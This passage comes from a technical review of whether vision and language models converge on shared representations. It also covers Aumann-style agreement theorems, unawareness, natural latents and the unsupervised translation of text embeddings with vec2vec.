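Shi and colleagues' own results do not settle the question either. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few to establish a trend. The results also depended on whether extreme values were clipped first, as Huh and colleagues had done. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, clipping changed the trend in CKA from −1.00 to 0.70 and the trend in neighbour overlap from −0.92 to 0.84, so the evidence for the Aristotelian hypothesis can also depend on how the data are prepared.

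### Coarse and fine agreement

Koepke and colleagues question whether neighbour overlap on 1,024 items measures local structure well. In such a small set, the ten nearest neighbours of a picture of a car may have little in common with it beyond showing vehicles. In a larger set, the nearest neighbours in an image model may be cars in the same pose, while those in a text model may be captions about the same make.

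Koepke and colleagues therefore compared DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA on up to 15 million pictures and captions. As the set grew, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 for k = 1. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger sets. The overlap between vision and language models was also stable when k was always 1% of the number of items. On a million items, more capable language models had higher overlaps only with this larger k. Koepke and colleagues conclude that images and text lead to a shared coarse structure, and that the supposedly local agreement in Gröger and colleagues' results is part of that structure.

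Shi and colleagues answer that when k is fixed, enlarging the test set means comparing the networks over shorter distances, so at least part of the fall is an effect of scale. They measured the overlap with k = 10 on test sets of 256 to 16,384 pictures. By chance alone, the overlap would halve each time the test set doubled. Between vision and language models, it typically fell by about a third per doubling, compared with about 14% between different vision models and less than 1% between copies of one language model trained from different random seeds.

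The two groups thus largely agree on the facts. The scale of the comparison changes, but the copies show that a finer scale does not necessarily reduce the overlap. Vision and language models seem to arrange very similar items differently.

Some of the difference may arise because captions leave things out. Koepke and colleagues tested this with machine-written descriptions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Longer descriptions made the models' representations more similar, but only up to 100 to 250 words. At that length, CKA between vision and language models was 83–92% of its value between vision models. For the rank correlation between all pairwise distances, which gives more weight to fine structure, the figure was only 51–58%.

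Different language models ordered the distances within a category in much the same way, so they had fine structure, but it was arranged differently from that of vision models. However, even 500 words cannot describe everything in a photograph, so part of this difference may come from information missing from the text. Koepke and colleagues suggest testing directly whether a picture can be reconstructed from a text.

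They also found that the measure is flawed because the overlap falls when there are more pictures per caption, even if the networks haven't changed. When one caption has twelve pictures, each picture's nearest neighbours are often other pictures with the same caption, while the caption's nearest neighbour is a different caption.

Finally, they checked whether the original trend held for newer language models. Among these models, better scores on tests of arithmetic, logic and general knowledge no longer went with greater overlap, and the original trend predicted each model's overlap less accurately than the new models' average overlap did. The trend partly held when they measured ability by how well the models predict text.

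### Neighbours, trees and distances

Gröger and colleagues contrasted neighbour overlap with CKA, which differs from it by both covering the whole data set and depending on numerical distances. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two differences with a measure that covers the whole data set but ignores numerical distances. They connected all items in each representation by a minimum spanning tree, the network of links with the smallest total length, and counted the links that two trees share.

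On 204 pairs of vision and language models, this overlap was always above chance and generally grew with model size, even after calibration. You and colleagues then gave each shared link a weight that depends on how well its lengths r and r' in the two representations match, after rescaling each representation:

w = exp(−|log(r/r')|/τ)

If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and almost zero for τ = 0.01. The average score fell to 83%, 35% and 5.5% of its unweighted value at these three settings, and weighting neighbour overlap the same way lowered it about as much. Stricter weights were bound to lower the scores, but they also flattened the trend with model size. You et al. conclude that networks converge on relations between items, both locally and globally, much more than on distances.

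The evidence for global convergence is weaker than it looks, because a minimum spanning tree always links every item to its nearest neighbour, so models that agree only on nearest neighbours will still share links. In the example of the dog, wolf, car, van, oak and elm, the two trees share three of their five links, and all three join nearest neighbours. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by real vision and language models were of this kind. The models also shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but with no clear trend in model size.

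Shi and colleagues attribute much of the dispute to differences in how strict the criteria are. If two networks agree on all distances, they also agree on the order of the distances, and therefore on all neighbours and spanning trees, but the reverse does not hold. The idealised argument of Huh and colleagues predicts agreement on all distances, but their main evidence concerned agreement on neighbours, a much weaker criterion.

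Shi and colleagues tested whether models order all distances the same way and differ only in how they stretch them. For 136 pairs of vision and language models, they looked for a rule that converts one model's squared distances into the other's. Allowing any increasing function instead of a straight line explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch, so the models differ in more than how they stretch distances.

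More training data does not necessarily bring representations into agreement. Shi and colleagues trained linear autoencoders, which compress their inputs and reconstruct them using only weighted sums. Without further constraints, none of the 48 pairs of training runs at any sample size met their criteria for agreement on distances, neighbours or CKA. With a penalty on large weights, the runs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples upwards. In a second theoretical model, learners with two different training objectives came to agree on the order of distances as the data grew, but not on the distances themselves. Image networks followed these predictions only in part. With 250,000 training images, for example, they agreed on neighbours even without the penalty.

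### What a shared representation would represent

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that even if future networks agreed on all distances, this would not show that they represent the structure of reality. They draw on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If an internal state occurs when an animal sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in bad light, the correlation alone does not settle whether the state represents dogs, or dogs and badly lit horses. Comparing two networks does not solve this problem, because both may have the same ambiguous state.

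Experimenters resolved a similar ambiguity with the earthworms by watching how the worms handled sticks whose ends differed only in taste. Landau and Keren likewise recommend studying how the rest of a network uses a representation. They note that the hypothesis also has a more modest reading, in which networks converge on a shared statistical model of their data. Their objection applies mainly to the stronger claim about reality.

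### Models trained on different camera views

Pictures and captions differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why their representations differ. *Social-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made a simpler comparison between two models trained on images of the same things taken from different angles. The models had the same architecture but shared no data or weights during training. Each was a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which sees part of an image and predicts the representation of the hidden parts instead of their pixels.

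Zhang and colleagues then looked for a matrix W that converts one model's representation z₁ into the other's:

z₂ ≈ W z₁

They fitted the linear map W to some pairs of images and tested it on others. On smallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, W explained 89% of the variance when one model had seen the toys from 0° and the other from 160°. For front and rear cameras on cars, it explained 85%.

When Zhang and colleagues used such maps to guide a new model's training towards an existing model's representation, the new model reached a target accuracy with 28% of the usual computation.

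They offer a theoretical reason for using linear maps. A JEPA model that predicts perfectly will still do so if its representation is multiplied by any invertible matrix and its predictor is adjusted to match. Two models that have learned the same factors may therefore differ by such a matrix. But the argument does not guarantee that any two models will learn the same factors.

As a control, Zhang and colleagues trained models on images with shuffled patches or pixels. They also compared other training methods:

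| Training on smallNORB | Variance explained | Neighbour overlap (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 99% | 0.88 |
| JEPA | 89% | 0.73 |
| Masked autoencoder | 88% | 0.69 |
| iBOT | 85% | 0.87 |
| DINO | 81% | 0.95 |
| SimCLR | 68% | 0.48 |
| Pixel autoencoder | 61% | 0.42 |
| JEPA, shuffled patches | 72% | 0.31 |
| JEPA, shuffled pixels | 62% | 0.14 |

Shuffling reduced both scores, so the spatial structure of the images contributed to the match. But the linear map still explained 62% of the variance when there were no shapes left to recognise. Shuffling an image's pixels preserves its overall brightness and its mix of light and dark, which may be similar from both angles. The 89% therefore does not measure how far the systems share a model of the toys. Subtracting 62 from 89 does not give the contribution of spatial structure either, because a model trained on intact images may rely on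 different features from one trained on shuffled ones.

Neighbour overlap shows the effect of shuffling more clearly than explained variance does. The pixel autoencoder on intact images and JEPA on shuffled pixels have almost the same explained variance, but their overlaps are 0.42 and 0.14. A good linear fit can therefore miss large differences in which items are close together.

The comparison also gives little reason to credit JEPA's way of predicting. MoCo v3 did better on both measures, and the masked autoencoder, which reconstructs pixels, did almost as well. On ImageNet, JEPA had the best linear fit of six methods, explaining 49% of the variance, although Zhang and colleagues report 87% for JEPA on ImageNet in another comparison. Because all these methods used vision transformers, the experiment provides evidence about models that see the same objects from different sides but does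 not test whether models with different architectures would match as well.

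## How agents with different evidence can agree

Two agents can agree about an object without having similar representations of it, as long as they can tell each other what they believe. Suppose two robots inspect objects on a conveyor belt. One has a sensor that reads "red" or "green", and the other has a sensor that reads "hot" or "cold". Neither sensor makes mistakes, and both robots know how often each combination occurs:

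| | Hot | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Green | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If red goes with hot and green with cold, the two readings match in 90% of cases.

### What the robots know before they talk

When the colour robot reads "red", the probability of "hot" rises from 0.5 to 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. The robot's uncertainty about the temperature was one bit before the reading and is now

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

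A "green" reading leaves the same uncertainty, so each colour reading gives about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the temperature. The table is symmetric, so a temperature reading gives the same amount of information about the colour.

If the robots pool their readings, they can identify all four combinations. Their pooled knowledge corresponds to the overlay of their two partitions, which mathematicians call the coarsest common refinement.

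Something is common knowledge if both robots know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Suppose the object is red and hot. The colour robot cannot rule out that it is red and cold. If it were, the temperature robot could not rule out that it is green and cold. If it were green and cold, the colour robot could not rule out that it is green and hot. This chain includes all four combinations.

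In general, such chains sort the states into groups, which form the finest common coarsening of the two partitions. Here there is only one group, so before they talk the robots have common knowledge only of what holds for all four combinations, such as the probabilities in the table. The robots with the colour and light sensors in the corridor were in the same position, but their readings were unrelated, whereas each robot here can guess the other's reading with 90% accuracy.

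Now the temperature robot announces that it is certain the object is hot. The colour robot's probability for "hot" rises from 0.9 to 1. If the object had been green, that probability would have risen from 0.1 to 1. The temperature is common knowledge after the announcement, but the colour is not, because the temperature robot is still only 90% sure that the object is red.

The order in which the robots speak matters. If the colour robot had announced 0.9 first, the temperature robot would have learned the colour, but its belief in "hot" would have stayed at 1. They would have kept disagreeing about "hot" until the temperature robot replied.

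### When the match is perfect

A closer match gives each robot more information about the other's reading, but common knowledge does not increase along with it:

| Match | Information about the other reading | Common knowledge of colour and temperature before talking |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 bits | no |
| 99% | 0.92 bits | no |
| 99.9% | 0.99 bits | no |
| 100% | 1 bit | yes |

As long as a red, cold object is possible, the chain still connects all four combinations. If color and temperature match perfectly, the two mixed combinations have probability zero and the robots can rule them out. Only "red and hot" and "green and cold" remain, and both robots' partitions separate these two. Distinguishing red from green is then the same as distinguishing hot from cold, so pooled and common knowledge coincide.

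The two distinctions are the same only under these probabilities. If somebody chills a red object and then puts it on the belt, the robots' reports will conflict, and neither robot's list will include a state that fits both reports.

Ay and Löhr sketch a general account of two agents in which each agent's outer world consists of a common world plus the other agent's sensors, internal state and actions. For example, the colour robot's outer world includes the temperature robot's memory but not its own memory. The colour robot might be able to tell whether the temperature robot's memory is full, but the two robots cannot share this distinction, because that memory is outside the temperature robot's outer world. Any distinction that both can make must be about the common world, which here contains the objects on the belt.

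Given a probability measure, the agents can also match distinctions that are not strictly identical. Ay and Löhr require the intersection of the two events to have full probability. Taken literally, this would allow only events that are certain to happen, so they presumably mean that the events may differ only by an event of probability zero. "Red" and "hot" meet this condition when they are perfectly correlated.

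Ay and Löhr expect two agents' worlds to usually be similar rather than identical. They suggest measuring the distance between the worlds but do not choose a measure. For a pair of distinctions, a simple measure is the probability that exactly one of them holds. In the original table, this probability is 0.1 for "red" and "hot".

### Aumann's agreement theorem

Both robots assign a probability of 0.9 to their readings matching, whatever they read. These equal beliefs are therefore common knowledge from the start. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two people with the same prior probabilities must have equal updated beliefs about an event if those beliefs are common knowledge, even if they are based on quite different evidence.

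The proof is short. Let A be the event, p the common prior, and P the group of the common coarsening that contains the true state. P is made up of whole groups P₁, P₂, … from the first person's partition. Since the first person's belief q₁ is common knowledge, it must be the same in all of them:

p(A and Pⱼ) = q₁ p(Pⱼ) for every j

Adding these equations gives p(A and P) = q₁ p(P), so q₁ is the probability of A given P. By the same argument for the second person, q₂ is also the probability of A given P, so q₁ = q₂. Aumann wrote that he published the result "with some diffidence" because it is mathematically trivial once the definitions are in place.

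Two people can know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Aumann's counterexample has four equally likely states, which can be the four tiles of the corridor. Suppose tiles 1 and 4 are slippery, and a trolley with two separate controllers stands on tile 1. The first controller reads a light sensor that distinguishes tiles {1, 2} from {3, 4}, and the second reads a bumper on the right that distinguishes {1, 2, 3} from {4}.

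The first controller assigns probability 1/2 to the trolley being on a slippery tile, and the second assigns 1/3. The first can work out the second's belief because it knows that the bumper is not touching the wall. The second can work out the first's because the first would assign 1/2 whichever half of the corridor the trolley was in. But the second cannot rule out tile 3. If the trolley were there, the first could not rule out tile 4, where the second would be certain that the tile is slippery. The second therefore does not know whether the first knows the second's belief.

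The controllers reach agreement by announcing their beliefs to each other. When the second controller announces 1/3, both can rule out tile 4. If the trolley were on tile 3, the first controller would now know that the tile was dry and would announce 0. The first controller announces 1/2 instead, so the second rules out tile 3 and changes its own belief to 1/2.

### Talking until beliefs agree

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that such an exchange always ends in agreement if the agents have a common prior and finite partitions. Whenever one agent announces its belief, the other removes every state in which the speaker would have announced something else:

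new group = old group ∩ {states in which the speaker would have announced the same belief}

With finitely many states, the groups can shrink only finitely many times. Once further announcements remove no states, the beliefs are common knowledge and Aumann's theorem applies.

The agents may end up with a different belief than if they had pooled their evidence. When the two robots share only their beliefs about whether their readings match, both keep saying 0.9 and neither learns anything. If they exchanged their readings, they would know at once whether they match. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare. For example, if "red and hot" has probability 0.46 and "green and cold" 0.44, the colour robot's belief in a match is 0.902 for a red object and 0.898 for a green one, so its first announcement reveals the colour. If the robot rounds its belief to two decimal places, it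 announces 0.90 in both cases and the colour stays hidden.

Agents may also repeat themselves for a long time before they change their minds. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, construct a conversation in which both agents keep saying 1/4 and then jump to 3/4. A small version needs three colours and three temperatures. Suppose 80 equally likely objects have these properties, and the robots discuss whether the object on the belt is metal:

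| | Hot | Warm | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 9 metal, 3 not | none | 24 not |
| Green | none | 3 metal | 9 not |
| Blue | 24 not | 8 metal | none |

The object is red and hot. A quarter of the objects of each colour are metal, so the colour robot announces 1/4, and the temperature robot learns nothing from this. A quarter of the hot objects are metal, so the temperature robot also announces 1/4. It would have announced 1 for a warm object and 0 for a cold one, so the colour robot now knows that the object is hot. Of the 12 red, hot objects, nine are metal, so the colour robot announces 3/4. It would have announced 0 for a blue, hot object, so the temperature robot now knows that the object is red and also moves to 3/4. The robots agreed on 1/4 at first, but that agreement was not common knowledge.

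Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that any finite series of announcements could be the start of such a rational exchange, except that once an agent announces a probability of 0 or 1, the other must agree immediately. A transcript of two people disagreeing therefore does not prove that either is irrational, unless one claimed to be certain.

### How much talk agreement takes

The guarantee that an exchange will end is of little use if it takes too long. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2004), proved that two agents who take turns announcing their estimates need at most

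1/(δε²)

messages before their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, 64 messages are enough to agree within 1/4 with probability 3/4, and 1,000 are enough to agree within 0.1 with probability 0.9. The bound does not depend on how much the agents know.

The proof uses the average square of each agent's estimate. The colour robot's estimate for "hot" is 0.9 or 0.1, with an average square of 0.41, and the temperature robot's is 1 or 0, with an average square of 0.5. If the colour robot speaks first, the temperature robot has the information in the colour robot's estimate as well as its own. When one agent has all the information in the other's estimate, the difference between their average squares equals their average squared disagreement, here 0.09. As long as the agents disagree by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the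 average square by more than δε². The average square cannot exceed 1, so the agents cannot disagree this much for more than 1/(δε²) messages.

Estimates can have many decimal places, so even a few messages might contain a lot of information. Aaronson shows that agents can also agree using two bits per message. Each agent imagines a third party who hears only the conversation, and says whether its own estimate is higher than, lower than or about the same as the third party's. The bound is then 3,072/(δε²), or about 197,000 messages in the first example, although Aaronson did not try to make the constant small.

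Agents can sometimes agree faster by sending noisy versions of their evidence than by announcing estimates. In one of Aaronson's examples, each agent has a long row of numbers hidden from the other, and the quantity they discuss depends on products of one agent's numbers with the other's. Each time an agent announces an estimate, it reveals a number that settles one disagreement but creates another, because the listener can now calculate a product that the speaker cannot. Announcing estimates therefore takes almost 1/ε² messages. Two messages are enough if each agent instead sends one batch of its numbers, with more random noise in the later ones.

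Calculating the estimates may be a bigger obstacle. Aaronson gives a procedure that agents with limited computing power can use to imitate ideal ones, but its running time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). That expression equals 262,144 even for agreement within 1/4 with probability 3/4. Aaronson acknowledges that the procedure is not practical.

A more basic difference between these exchanges and conversations between people is the reply that the speaker expects. An agent that has just announced its estimate should expect the listener's new estimate to equal its own on average. For example, after the colour robot announces 0.9 for "hot", it expects a reply of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, which averages 0.9. People who start an argument rarely expect the other side to move that far towards their view.

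### Different priors and unknown evidence

All these results assume a common prior. Suppose the readings match 90% of the time under the colour robot's prior, but only 50% of the time under the temperature robot's. For every object, the robots' probabilities that the readings match are then 0.9 and 0.5. These probabilities can be common knowledge, but announcing them will not change either one.

The robots could bet on whether their readings match. If the colour robot pays the other robot 0.7 for a ticket that pays 1 when they match, each expects to gain 0.2. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (2024) proves that agents lack a common prior exactly when there is an agreeable trade between them.

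Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi's argument that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. He concedes that the theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree, but adds that they may suspect each other of systematic errors. Aaronson supports Harsanyi's view by asking what made two people's prior probabilities differ. He argues that any influence one names, such as a teacher or a friend, is part of their experience, and that they had the same priors before it. He admits that this reasoning may end with differences in their genes. Engineers can avoid the problem by giving both robots the same priors, but this makes the robots agree whether or not those priors are correct.

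The agents must also know what kind of evidence each of them might have. Aumann illustrates this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. Someone who has tossed it once and got heads believes the next toss will be heads with probability 2/3, and so does someone who has tossed it four times and got three heads. If two people announce 2/3 and 1/3, and both know that each had one toss, they will settle on 1/2. If they don't know how many tosses the other had, each may give more weight to their own. They will still agree eventually, but only because the theorem assumes they also share a prior for the number of tosses.

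Aumann argues that this assumption does not make the result less general, because a complete description of the world already includes who has received what information. Aaronson points out a difficulty for real agents. If two robots each store n bits, it is hard to see how either could represent every possible state of the other's memory as well as its own. He leaves this unresolved, but notes that only a small part of an agent's memory is likely to matter for any one topic.

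If messages take an uncertain time to arrive, their content may never become common knowledge in the usual sense. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) redefines common knowledge in terms of the time at which each agent acts, which may differ between agents, and proves an agreement theorem for this definition.

### When an agent lacks the concept

A more serious failure occurs when the agents do not have the same list of possible states. Suppose the colour robot's list contains only "red" and "green". It cannot assign any probability to "hot", not even 0.5. When the other robot announces that the object is hot, the colour robot cannot rule out the states in which the object is cold, because none of its states includes temperature. More messages of the same kind do not help, and Aaronson's bound does not apply, because it assumes that both agents are estimating the same quantity.

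Economists call this unawareness. An agent is unaware of an event if it does not know that the event has occurred, and does not know that it does not know. With partitions this is impossible, because an agent that cannot tell whether an event has occurred always knows that it cannot. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) cites a 1998 result by Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini that a single list of states allows only a trivial kind of unawareness, in which an agent that is unaware of anything is unaware of everything.

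Heifetz and colleagues therefore use several lists with richer or poorer vocabularies. For the robots, the richest list contains all four combinations of colour and temperature. Two poorer lists contain only "red" and "green" or only "hot" and "cold", and the poorest contains a single blank state. Each state in a richer list has a shorter version in the poorer ones, so "red and hot" becomes "red" in the colour list. In that shorter state, "the object is hot" is neither true nor false. An agent that considers only such states possible is unaware of both "the object is hot" and "the object is not hot", so it cannot consider whether the object is hot.

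In one example, a firm worth 100 Taler is for sale. An innovation would add 10 to its value, and a lawsuit would subtract 10. The buyer is aware of the possible innovation but not the lawsuit, while the owner is aware of the possible lawsuit but not the innovation. At a price of 100, the buyer expects to get a firm worth 100 or 110, and the owner expects to give up one worth 90 or 100. Neither is suspicious of the other's willingness to trade, because each assumes the other is unaware of the event they have in mind and values the firm at exactly 100. Both strictly prefer to trade, and it is common knowledge that both are willing, which is impossible in a standard model with partitions.

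Such disagreements have limits. *Unawareness, beliefs, and speculative trade* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2013) proves that agents with a common prior cannot be commonly certain that both strictly prefer to trade, even when they are unaware of some possibilities. In the sale, each side thinks the other is indifferent. The paper also proves a version of Aumann's agreement theorem for agents with unawareness.

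It is less clear whether unawareness requires several lists of states. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) constructs a model with a single list of five states, a common prior and non-trivial unawareness. Speculative trade can occur in this model too.

The robots can still agree about events that both can describe. Suppose the temperature robot has all four combinations on its list, while the colour robot has only the two colours. After reading "hot", the temperature robot can announce that the object is red with probability 0.9. If the colour robot replies that it is certain the object is red, they agree. But the temperature robot cannot explain why it started at 0.9.

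The colour robot could extend its list by treating the temperature robot's messages as a new kind of reading. It could then separate objects that prompt the message "hot" from objects that prompt "cold". If the temperature robot is honest, these groups are exactly the hot objects and the cold objects, although the colour robot could not learn from the messages that they are about heat.

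## When one agent's concepts can be translated into another's

The colour robot translates one of the temperature robot's concepts into its own terms by sorting objects according to whether the temperature robot sends the message "hot". It can do this because the temperature robot labels every object. Agents that learn separately may have no such labels, and then it isn't obvious that a translation exists.

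### Same predictions, different terms

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, trace the difficulty of translating concepts between agents to a 1975 paper by the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Two models can make exactly the same predictions about everything observable but explain it in quite different internal terms, so a term in one may have no counterpart in the other. Aumann's theorem does not help, because it assumes that the agents already share a list of possible states.

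One agent's concept can be translated into another's terms if the second agent's variables determine the concept's value. The robot that describes blocks by size and brightness and the robot that uses the mixtures u and v can translate in both directions, although each needs both of the other's numbers to calculate one of its own. In the ring with two doors, translation works in only one direction. A robot with the four-cell model can work out the state of the two-cell model, since cells 1 and 3 have doors and cells 2 and 4 have walls, but a robot with the two-cell model has no variable that separates cell 1 from cell 3.

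Anyone who has both models can check this. Wentworth and Lorell consider the case where one agent, Alice, knows only her own model and that another agent, Bob, makes the same predictions. They look for concepts that Bob's variables determine, whatever his model is.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as readings from two places or two times. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Two conditions matter for a latent variable Λ:

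- Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ contains no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A natural latent meets both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Measurements in either of two distant regions give practically the same temperature. Once the temperature is known, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one region give practically no information about those in the other.

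Their main theorem is that a mediating latent determines every redundant latent. Suppose Λ mediates and Λ' is redundant, but for some value of Λ, Λ' could be either a or b. Given that value, X₁ and X₂ vary independently, so X₁ will sometimes indicate a while X₂ indicates b. But redundancy means that X₁ and X₂ always indicate the same value of Λ', so each value of Λ must allow only one value of Λ'.

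Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, meaning that it explains the whole connection between them. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, meaning that it is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, so Bob's latent determines it. Only a redundant latent gives Alice this guarantee. Once X₁ is known, it can provide no further information about X₂, so Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, and Alice's would then have to be a function of X₁. He could also use X₂, so hers would have to be a function of X₂ as well. If both agents use natural latents, they can translate in both directions.

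On the conveyor belt, X₁ could be an object's colour and X₂ its temperature. If red always goes with hot and green with cold, which of the two kinds an object is is a natural latent. If they match only 90% of the time, only a constant function of the colour can always agree with a function of the temperature. Exact redundancy therefore fails in the same cases as common knowledge did.

The theorem also has an approximate version. Let ε_red be the uncertainty about Λ' that remains after someone has observed only one part, and ε_med the information that the parts still share for someone who knows Λ. The uncertainty about Λ' for someone who knows Λ is then at most

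ε_med + 2ε_red

Colour mediates exactly because it is X₁. At a 99.9% match, knowing the temperature leaves only 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the colour, so colour is very nearly a natural latent. At a 90% match, it leaves the 0.47 bits calculated earlier. Unlike common knowledge, translation therefore gets worse gradually as the match weakens.

### A coin flipped 2,000 times

Suppose a coin's probability of heads, p, is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, and somebody flips the coin 2,000 times. Let X₁ be the first 1,000 flips and X₂ the rest. Given p, X₁ contains no information about X₂, so p mediates exactly between them. Either half also gives a good estimate of p, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/1000), which is at most about 0.016.

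The division into halves matters because a single flip reveals very little about p. If Alice and Bob treated the flips as 2,000 separate observations, p would be far from redundant, so they must agree on a suitable way to divide what they observe.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate the errors for a simpler latent: whether most of the first 1,000 flips were heads. The second half of the flips leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this majority. Nearly all of it comes from coins with p within about 0.03 of 1/2, which could easily land mostly heads or mostly tails. The general formula gives a bound of about 0.12 bits for someone who knows p. But the first half determines its own majority exactly, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero and the bound falls to 0.058 bits. If Bob's model contains p, he can usually work out what Alice means by "mostly heads".

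The majority is not a natural latent, however, because it explains little of the connection between the halves. If there are 900 heads in the first half, there will probably be about 900 in the second, too, and not 600. The halves share about 3.9 bits of information in total. Approximate calculations show what different latents leave over:

| Latent | Uncertainty after observing only the second half | Information the halves still share |
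|---|---|---|
| Majority of the first half | 0.06 bits | 2.9 bits |
| Share of heads in the first half, to the nearest tenth | 0.5 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Exact value of p | no limit | none |

No finite number of flips reveals the exact value of p, because p has infinitely many digits. A rougher value is easier to recover from half of the flips but explains less. Whether p counts as an approximate natural latent therefore depends on how precisely the agents state it and how much error they accept.

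### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities to the observations. This assumption fails if Bob is much better at predicting them than Alice. Some pairs of observations also have no interesting natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell note that even when a translation exists, the agents still have to work out which of each other's words refer to which latents.

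Redundancy also excludes many things that people care about, because typical sensor readings do not determine them. Suppose two cameras point at a diamond, and a thief feeds both the same false picture. The pictures match, so they have a natural latent, but that latent is what the pictures show, not whether the diamond is there.

Wentworth also proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, a broader claim that many kinds of agents will come to use the same concepts because of how the world is structured. Wentworth and Lorell cite the success of language and the similarities between neural networks as their main evidence that concepts converge in practice, although researchers dispute how far networks converge.

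*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that agents share concepts mainly because the agents are alike. An agent with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue", while an identical agent with a colour camera may. Goals can also shape which concepts an agent forms. In one example, an agent sees a 6 × 6 grid of black and white pixels and can flip their colours. If it scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, a short program for the task will use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". If it scores points for white pixels around the edge and black ones in the middle, a short program will use "edge" and "middle". A program with unlimited memory needs none of these concepts, since it can have a separate instruction for every pixel.

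A defender of the hypothesis replied in the discussion below the essay that agents with different sensors can still converge but need to be more capable to do so. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. An agent with narrow goals may use only some of the natural concepts, but these should come from the same limited set. The defender accepted that the hypothesis would be false if highly capable, general-purpose agents failed to converge because their goals or constraints differed.

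This reply deals with the pixel game, whose agents are very narrow, but it also means that simple agents provide little evidence either way. The infrared example is weaker than it looks, because people learned about infrared by building instruments that respond to it, such as thermal cameras. They extended their own sensors and so converged with agents that sense infrared directly.

Other critics point out that today's networks learn from photographs people chose to take and texts people chose to write, so the networks' similarities may reflect this common origin. Adding satellite images and medical scans would not remove the problem, because people also designed the instruments that produce them. Some critics add that even temperature depends on choices about how to group microscopic states. This limits the claim that every observer would arrive at temperature, because agents that divide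 a system differently may find different latents. These critics also object that temperature has no single microscopic basis, since both a gas and the radiation in an oven have a temperature. That does not count against temperature as a natural latent, which only has to connect the parts of one system.

Whether a concept can be translated may also depend on what kind of concept it is. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests that concepts for perceptible things such as dogs and tables are likely to survive as an agent becomes more capable, because there may be no better way to pick them out. Concepts in physics are less likely to survive. For example, people have replaced most of the ancient Greeks' physics but kept their concept of a dog.

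### Translating text embeddings without a dictionary

To learn a translation, researchers usually need paired examples, such as the pairs of images used to fit the linear maps in *Social-JEPA*. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for translating text embeddings without paired examples. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network produces for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Lists from different networks can't be compared directly.

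Jha and colleagues imagine someone who has obtained a database of embeddings, but neither the original texts nor the network that produced them. That person does have another embedding network and a collection of different texts. Their method, vec2vec, converts an embedding into a shared form with an adapter for its own network, passes it through a common network, and converts the result with an adapter for the target network. Training adjusts these parts to meet four demands:

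- Other networks, called discriminators, try to tell translated embeddings from real ones, and embeddings from the two sources apart in the shared form. Both should be hard.
- An embedding that goes into the shared form and back to its own network's form should return unchanged.
- So should one that goes to the other network's form and back.
- Translation should preserve how similar the embeddings in a group are to one another.

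Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two separate sets of a million passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and answers from Wikipedia. They then translated the embedding of a new text and checked whether the closest of several thousand real embeddings belonged to the same text. The table covers pairs of networks with different underlying language models:

| Texts | Candidates | Closest embedding is the right one |
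|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Natural Questions, translated into CLIP | 8,192 | 0–35% |
| Natural Questions, translated from CLIP | 8,192 | 0–72% |

CLIP is a network trained on both images and text. Without translation, the closest embedding was almost never the right one for these pairs. Three of the other networks were based on the language model BERT, and their embeddings matched 99–100% of the time without translation, so success with those pairs is not evidence that vec2vec works.

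The medical records show why the choice of measure matters. Translated embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.66 to 0.85 with the correct ones, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. But the embeddings of many other records were closer to the translation than the correct one was. A translation can therefore be close to the correct embedding without identifying the right text.

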